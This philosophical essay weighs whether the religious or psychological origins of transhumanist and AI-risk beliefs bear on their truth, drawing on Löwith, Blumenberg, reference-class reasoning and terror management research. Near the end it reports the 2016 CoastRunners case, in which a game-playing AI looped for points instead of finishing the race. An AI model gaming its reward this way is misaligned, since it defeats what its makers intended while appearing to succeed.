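Critics trace transhumanism to Christianity and eugenics, and defenders reply that people in China and India also sought immortality. Even if both are right about the history, we wouldn't know whether anyone can live for a thousand years, or whether people could control a machine that plans better than they do.

Pliny the Elder passed on a story that Hippocrates invented medicine by copying cures from tablets in temples. The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg (1983) adds in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* that an early historian of philosophy thought Hippocrates' enemies had made this up. But even if the story is true, it shouldn't worry a patient, because whether a treatment for fever works doesn't depend on where the doctor found it.

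### The genetic fallacy

Someone who accepts or rejects a belief merely because of where it came from commits the *genetic fallacy*. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, illustrates it with the argument that smoking bans are suspect because Nazi Germany had one. The argument fails because we have overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and we would have found it without the Nazis.

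People can make the same mistake in a belief's favour. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who supports gun control only to win votes. Her motive doesn't make the policy wrong. If supporting it cost her donations, we might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make the policy right. Likewise, tracing life extension back to Daoism would not make it any more feasible.

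Early Christians also argued about where ideas came from. Augustine told them to take whatever was true from the pagan philosophers, as the Israelites had taken Egyptian gold and silver. Two centuries earlier, Tertullian thought it better to remain ignorant about the nature of the soul than to learn about it from people who had worked it out without revelation. Blumenberg points out that both men cared about who rightfully owned a truth. An argument over whether immortality is "really" a Christian or a Daoist idea is also about ownership, and settling it would not show how long people can live.

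### When an origin does count against a belief

Origins can still matter, because some causes of belief depend on the facts and others don't. If you believe the cat is on the mat because you saw it there in daylight, the cause of your belief is a good reason to think it true. If you believe it because a magic eight-ball (a toy that gives random answers) came up "yes", your belief has no support. It could still be true, since, as Klement notes, an eight-ball gets half of all yes-or-no questions right.

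We can infer that a belief is probably false from what caused it only if that cause misleads people more often than not. Klement thinks such causes are rare, and sees little reason to count wishful thinking among them. Most wishful thinkers who feel sure they will win the lottery lose, but that is because winning was unlikely to begin with, and wishing doesn't make it any less likely.

A genealogical argument works when people would hold a belief whether or not it were true, and nobody has independent evidence for it. Their belief is then not evidence for or against the claim, so we should give the claim the same probability as before we heard that anyone believed it.

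Ray Kurzweil misses his father and expects technology to bring him back in some form. If he would expect this no matter what neuroscientists discovered, his confidence shouldn't make us more confident. But we can check his arguments about the growth of computing power without knowing anything about his family. An idea's origin matters most to people who have to take someone's word for it. If a nurse fears AI only because a famous researcher does, the nurse has good reason to ask how the researcher came to fear it. An engineer who has studied the evidence has much less reason to ask.

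The same test applies to people who are calm about AI. A company that sells AI has a motive to believe its products are controllable, and most parents want to believe their children will be safe. If these motives would keep people calm whatever the facts were, their calm is not evidence that we are safe.

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan uses the term "genealogical anxiety" for the worry that a belief's origins might discredit it. In *Genealogy, epistemology and worldmaking* (2019), she doubts that exposing those origins undermines our justification for the belief as easily as people suppose. One difficulty is that every belief has a history. Someone who rejects racial hierarchy today might well have accepted it if born in London in 1750, but that is no reason to be less sure that it is wrong.

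### Is progress a borrowed promise of salvation?

The best-known genealogical argument about modern ideas of the future is Karl Löwith's, in *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*. He argued that the Greeks expected states to grow and decay like living things. The historian Polybius thought constitutions changed in a natural cycle, and admired the general Scipio for reflecting, after the fall of Carthage, that Rome would one day fall too. Hebrew prophets and then Christians expected history to reach a goal. Löwith thought only people with such an expectation could ask what history as a whole means.

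In 1681 the French bishop Bossuet published a history of the world from the Creation to Charlemagne, in which providence guides events. Voltaire's *Essay on the Manners and Mind of Nations* (1756) continued the story from Charlemagne, but replaced God's will with human reason and providence with progress. Löwith concludes that modern believers in progress have kept the Christian outlook towards a future fulfilment, so "we are still Jews and Christians", however little we think of ourselves that way.

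Blumenberg replied that anyone who makes this charge has to prove it, as they would if they claimed that someone had taken church property. They have to identify the same idea in both places, show that it belonged to Christians first, and show that someone took it from them. He thought the charge failed this test in the case of progress. In Christian eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect the future to grow out of what people are already doing. Also, by the time the idea of progress appeared, Christians viewed the end of the world with more dread than hope.

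He thought progress had other sources. Astronomers had found that comparing observations over longer periods made their measurements more accurate, which showed that knowledge could accumulate over generations. Writers in seventeenth-century France argued that modern authors did not have to treat the ancients as permanent models. Even the idea that progress is endless came partly from disappointment that physics and medicine could not be completed in one lifetime, as Descartes had hoped.

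Blumenberg still had to explain why so many theories of progress sound religious. He argued that Christian theologians had claimed to know the purpose of all history. When people stopped believing the theologians' answer, they still felt that the question of history's purpose needed answering, so they stretched the modest idea that knowledge can accumulate into a law of all history. He called this *reoccupation*, because a new idea moves into the place that an old one has left. Christians had once done the same with Greek questions. The New Testament is vague about what salvation will be like, so theologians described it as contemplation, the Greek philosophers' ideal of happiness.

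Blumenberg accused Löwith of treating an idea as a fixed substance that passes unchanged from one age to another. Detlaf has since defended Löwith against this charge in *Karl Löwith’s secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg’s critique*. Blumenberg and Löwith may also have been answering different questions, so both may be partly right. Blumenberg mostly asked what caused people to believe in progress, while Löwith asked where they got the idea that history has a final goal.

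By Löwith's argument, the Singularity is the Christian last age without God. Blumenberg's argument is more useful because it lets us separate a modest idea from the old question people have stretched it to answer. The modest idea is that machines can do more every year and may soon do most things better than we can. Kurzweil's last epoch, in which the universe wakes up, also answers the old question of what the universe is for. Someone can reject his answer, or decide that the question doesn't need one, and still accept the modest idea.

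Moynihan gives an example of a religious expectation that outlasted religious belief. Bertrand Russell was a firm atheist, but the thought that the universe would eventually run down filled him with self-pity. Moynihan thinks this makes sense only if part of Russell still expected something to last forever. A futurist who finds life pointless unless our descendants fill the galaxies may have a similar expectation, but a parent can want to prevent extinction this century without it.

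Neither Löwith nor Blumenberg can tell us whether AI will transform the world. Even if Löwith was right, he explained why Europeans expect history to have a climax but did not show that one isn't coming.

### The argument from failed prophecy

Other critics rely on a track record, which can be better evidence than an idea's origin. They argue that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so we should expect the latest prediction to be wrong too. The strength of this argument depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases we use to judge a new one.

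Ryan Briggs made the argument in *The AI messiah* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagines a man who announces that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. The man says that there will be heaven on earth if we are ready, and that we will all die if we aren't. Briggs thinks that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want) belong to the same reference class, claims that a godlike being will soon arrive and either save or destroy us, depending on our preparations. He gives arguments of this kind almost no weight.

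Suppose we found 200 such claims, all false. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the next claim has a 1 in 202 chance of being true, or about 0.5 per cent. That is a reasonable starting point, but we should then adjust it for evidence about the particular case. Evidence 50 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't would raise the probability to about 20 per cent. The man in Briggs's example has no such evidence, but people who warn about AI can at least point to machines that already exist and are getting more capable.

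The starting probability also depends heavily on the choice of reference class. One reply to Briggs compared the arrival of AI to the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, when a small number of strangers with better technology overwhelmed large societies. That class would give a much higher starting probability, but it is also biased, because it is a list of disasters, just as Briggs's is a list of failures. To apply the method evenly, we should choose the class before looking at the results.

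Briggs later narrowed his claim. He still found the resemblance to messianic prophecy striking, but he took seriously a reader's suggestion that AI might be a real danger, and that people fall back on a familiar Christian story because the danger is hard to describe. He also said that his argument should not make anyone complacent about AI. This is quite a large concession because it makes his comparison mainly a criticism of how people talk about AI.

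A student of philosophy and religious studies made a second argument on the same forum by comparing three groups that warn of catastrophe. Evangelicals who predict the end of the world rely on scripture and have always been wrong. Climate scientists have a good record, with all 17 older models in one review correctly predicting warming. The student argued that AI researchers are more like the evangelicals. They made grand promises in the 1950s and 1960s that a British government review found unfulfilled in 1973, and Japan spent about $850 million on an ambitious AI project that ended in disappointment in 1992. The student accepted that AI is a real danger but concluded that climate change deserves higher priority.

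Here the reference class is AI researchers' own past predictions, which is better than Briggs's because it involves the same field. But those researchers expected machines to improve faster than they did, and more recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted how AI would score on several tests a year later, and it did much better in mathematics than they expected. The comparison with climate science is also uneven, because the 17 models predicted temperatures, not the collapse of civilisation. We should compare them with predictions about what AI can do, and compare predictions of extinction from AI with predictions of extinction from climate change. Nobody has yet been able to confirm either kind of extinction prediction.

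As another reason for distrust, the student says that the story of an AI apocalypse shares a history with the Christian one. This argument is about the story's origins, and it adds little if we can examine the field's record directly.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) groups warnings about AI with earlier predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilisation, through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming, and leaves out religion. It concludes that the demand for such apocalypses is "much greater than the supply". This grouping is fairer to AI because all the predictions are about technology. But some of them have not failed yet, since nuclear weapons still exist and the planet is still getting warmer. Other disasters may have been smaller because people listened to the warnings, and a prediction that fails because people acted on it shouldn't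 count against the next one.

A looser version of the argument cites past warnings about anything new. algon33's *The doomers were right* describes people recalling warnings that coffee shops would destroy the social order, that machines would put textile workers out of work, and that books would harm our memories. Several of these are poor examples of false alarms. Mechanised looms did ruin the hand-loom weavers. In 1789 Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café, two days before the storming of the Bastille, so a king had some reason to worry about coffee houses. The list also leaves out tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol, which people did not worry about enough.

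### Would we have noticed if the prophets had been right?

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post from the blog Cold Button Issues, answers Briggs by arguing that survivors will always find that every prediction of extinction has failed, however dangerous their world is, because extinction would leave nobody to record a successful one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this bias "anthropic shadow" and think it leads us to underestimate risks such as asteroids.

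One commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that a high level of risk affects whether we exist only by making a catastrophe more likely. Once we know that no catastrophe happened, the commenter said, our existence is no further evidence about the risk, so we can use the ordinary record. Another commenter replied that this case is special because nobody can observe their own absence, and the two did not settle the disagreement.

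When a predicted disaster would have left nobody alive to observe it, the prediction's failure may be weak evidence against the method behind it. Religious prophecy doesn't raise this problem. If Christ had returned in 1844, as William Miller's followers expected, there would have been plenty of witnesses, so the failure of that prediction is good evidence against Miller's method. Even for disasters that would kill everyone, we can check smaller predictions that the same people made. Someone who thinks an AI might kill everyone should also have views about what AI will do next year.

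### What it means when many peoples share a belief

Defenders of AI futurism sometimes make the opposite argument, inferring that an idea is true from how widely it has spread. This isn't always a mistake. Klement describes a person who is sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but can't remember why. The best explanation may be that they heard it on the news, in which case it is probably true. Similarly, if people who have never met believe the same thing, perhaps they each discovered it.

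People in different cultures may hold the same belief because they share a psychology that produces it, or because one culture got it from another, as Europeans may have got the hope of an elixir from China. The belief's recurrence is evidence that it is true only if people had good reasons for holding it.

Here is an invented example. Three villages believe that a certain mountain herb lengthens life. Before hearing this, we thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it does. If the herb works, a village has an 80 per cent chance of coming to believe in it, and if it doesn't, a 40 per cent chance. Each village's belief is therefore twice as likely if the herb works, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2. The calculation is the same as for descent, with truth in place of ancestry:

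- If the villages are independent, the three ratios multiply to 8. Our odds go from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, and the probability rises from 10 to 47 per cent.
- If two of the villages simply copied the third, we have only one witness. The odds become 2 to 9, and the probability rises to 18 per cent.
- If fear of death would give each village an 80 per cent chance of believing in the herb whether or not it works, each ratio is 1. The probability stays at 10 per cent, and would do so even with 300 villages.

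In the last case the villagers might still be right, but we would have to test the herb to find out.

### Does fear of death explain belief?

The idea that people believe in immortality because they fear death is very old. In the 1980s psychologists turned it into terror management theory, according to which people cling to their culture's beliefs to control their fear of dying. Researchers test the theory by reminding some participants of their own death (*mortality salience*) and seeing whether their attitudes change. In 2006 Ara Norenzayan and Ian Hansen reported that students who had just written about their own death described themselves as more religious.

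In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues had American students write about either their own death or watching television. Those who wrote about death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Richard Klein and colleagues tried to repeat this in *Many Labs 4* (2022), with 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories, and found no effect, even in laboratories that had followed the original researchers' advice. Supporters of the theory objected to how the team had selected the data, but when Julia Haaf and colleagues tried many other ways of selecting it, most of the results counted against the effect.

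The failed replication was about patriotism, so it doesn't show that fear of death has no influence on religious belief. But the original finding was a classic, and the failure to replicate it makes similar experiments with small samples less convincing. Surveys don't show a simple link either. Jonathan Jong and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of religion and fear of death in 2018, and more than half found no connection. This result is hard to interpret, because fear of death may lead people to faith, which may then reduce the fear.

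So we can't assume that fear of death produced all the hopes of immortality in China, India and California, but we can't rule it out. In the example of the three villages, this means each ratio might lie between 1 and 2. If each ratio were 1.2, the villages' agreement would raise the probability from 10 per cent to only 16 per cent.

Fear of death also explains the transhumanists' hopes much better than it explains warnings about AI. Someone terrified of dying has a motive to believe that software will save them and that AI won't kill them. Critics who attribute both the hopes and the warnings to this fear need to explain why it would lead people to believe something that makes them more afraid.

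### Wishes, values and predictions

The spread of an idea matters in different ways depending on whether it is a wish, a value or a prediction. "I want to live for a thousand years" is a wish. If people in both ancient China and modern California have had it, it is not peculiar to Californians, and a politician deciding whether to fund research on ageing may want to know how common it is. But a wish can't be true or false, and we can't learn whether it will come true by counting the people who share it.

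"A longer life is better than a shorter one" is a value judgment. If people in many traditions think carefully and reach the same judgment from different starting points, that is some reason to take it seriously. Philosophers disagree about how strong that reason is, partly because evolution could have given us all the same attitude whether or not it is correct. Widespread agreement can also be badly wrong, as it was when people in a great many societies accepted slavery. Agreement still matters in practice, because offering a treatment is less of an imposition if most people would welcome it, whether or not they are right to want it.

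Widespread belief in a prediction, such as "people will live for a thousand years" or "an advanced AI will escape our control", is evidence for it only if the people who believe it have some access to the facts. Those who told stories about the golem may have understood human overconfidence very well, but they knew nothing about machine learning. We can use their stories to decide what to look for in an AI system, but not to estimate how likely we are to find it. For the same reason, if no ancient people had imagined a disobedient machine, that would not be evidence that AI will stay under our control.

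### Checking predictions about AI

We can check a prediction about AI by breaking it into parts and testing them. For the warning that people could lose control of AI to be right, AI systems must, among other things, become highly capable and sometimes act in ways their makers do not want. We already have some evidence on both points.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a useful test of AI capability because its problems are new each year and the marking doesn't depend on anyone's view of AI. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Anyone who had predicted that machines would not manage this for decades was wrong, whatever their reasons. Success at mathematics doesn't show that a machine can run a company, so other abilities need separate tests.

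A standard example of unintended AI behaviour comes from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course, and expected it to learn to finish the race. Instead it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but it scored higher than human players usually did.

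The boat shows that a system can be very good at earning its reward and still do something its makers did not want. It is not evidence that AI will wipe us out, which would also require systems that people could not stop. Forecasts of superhuman AI will look less plausible if agents stop improving at longer tasks for several years, and forecasts of losing control will look less plausible if developers find a way to train much more capable models that reliably stay within their instructions. A Buddhist engineer in Bangkok and a Catholic one in Boston could examine the same test records and agree about what the systems did, even if they disagree about what happens after death.
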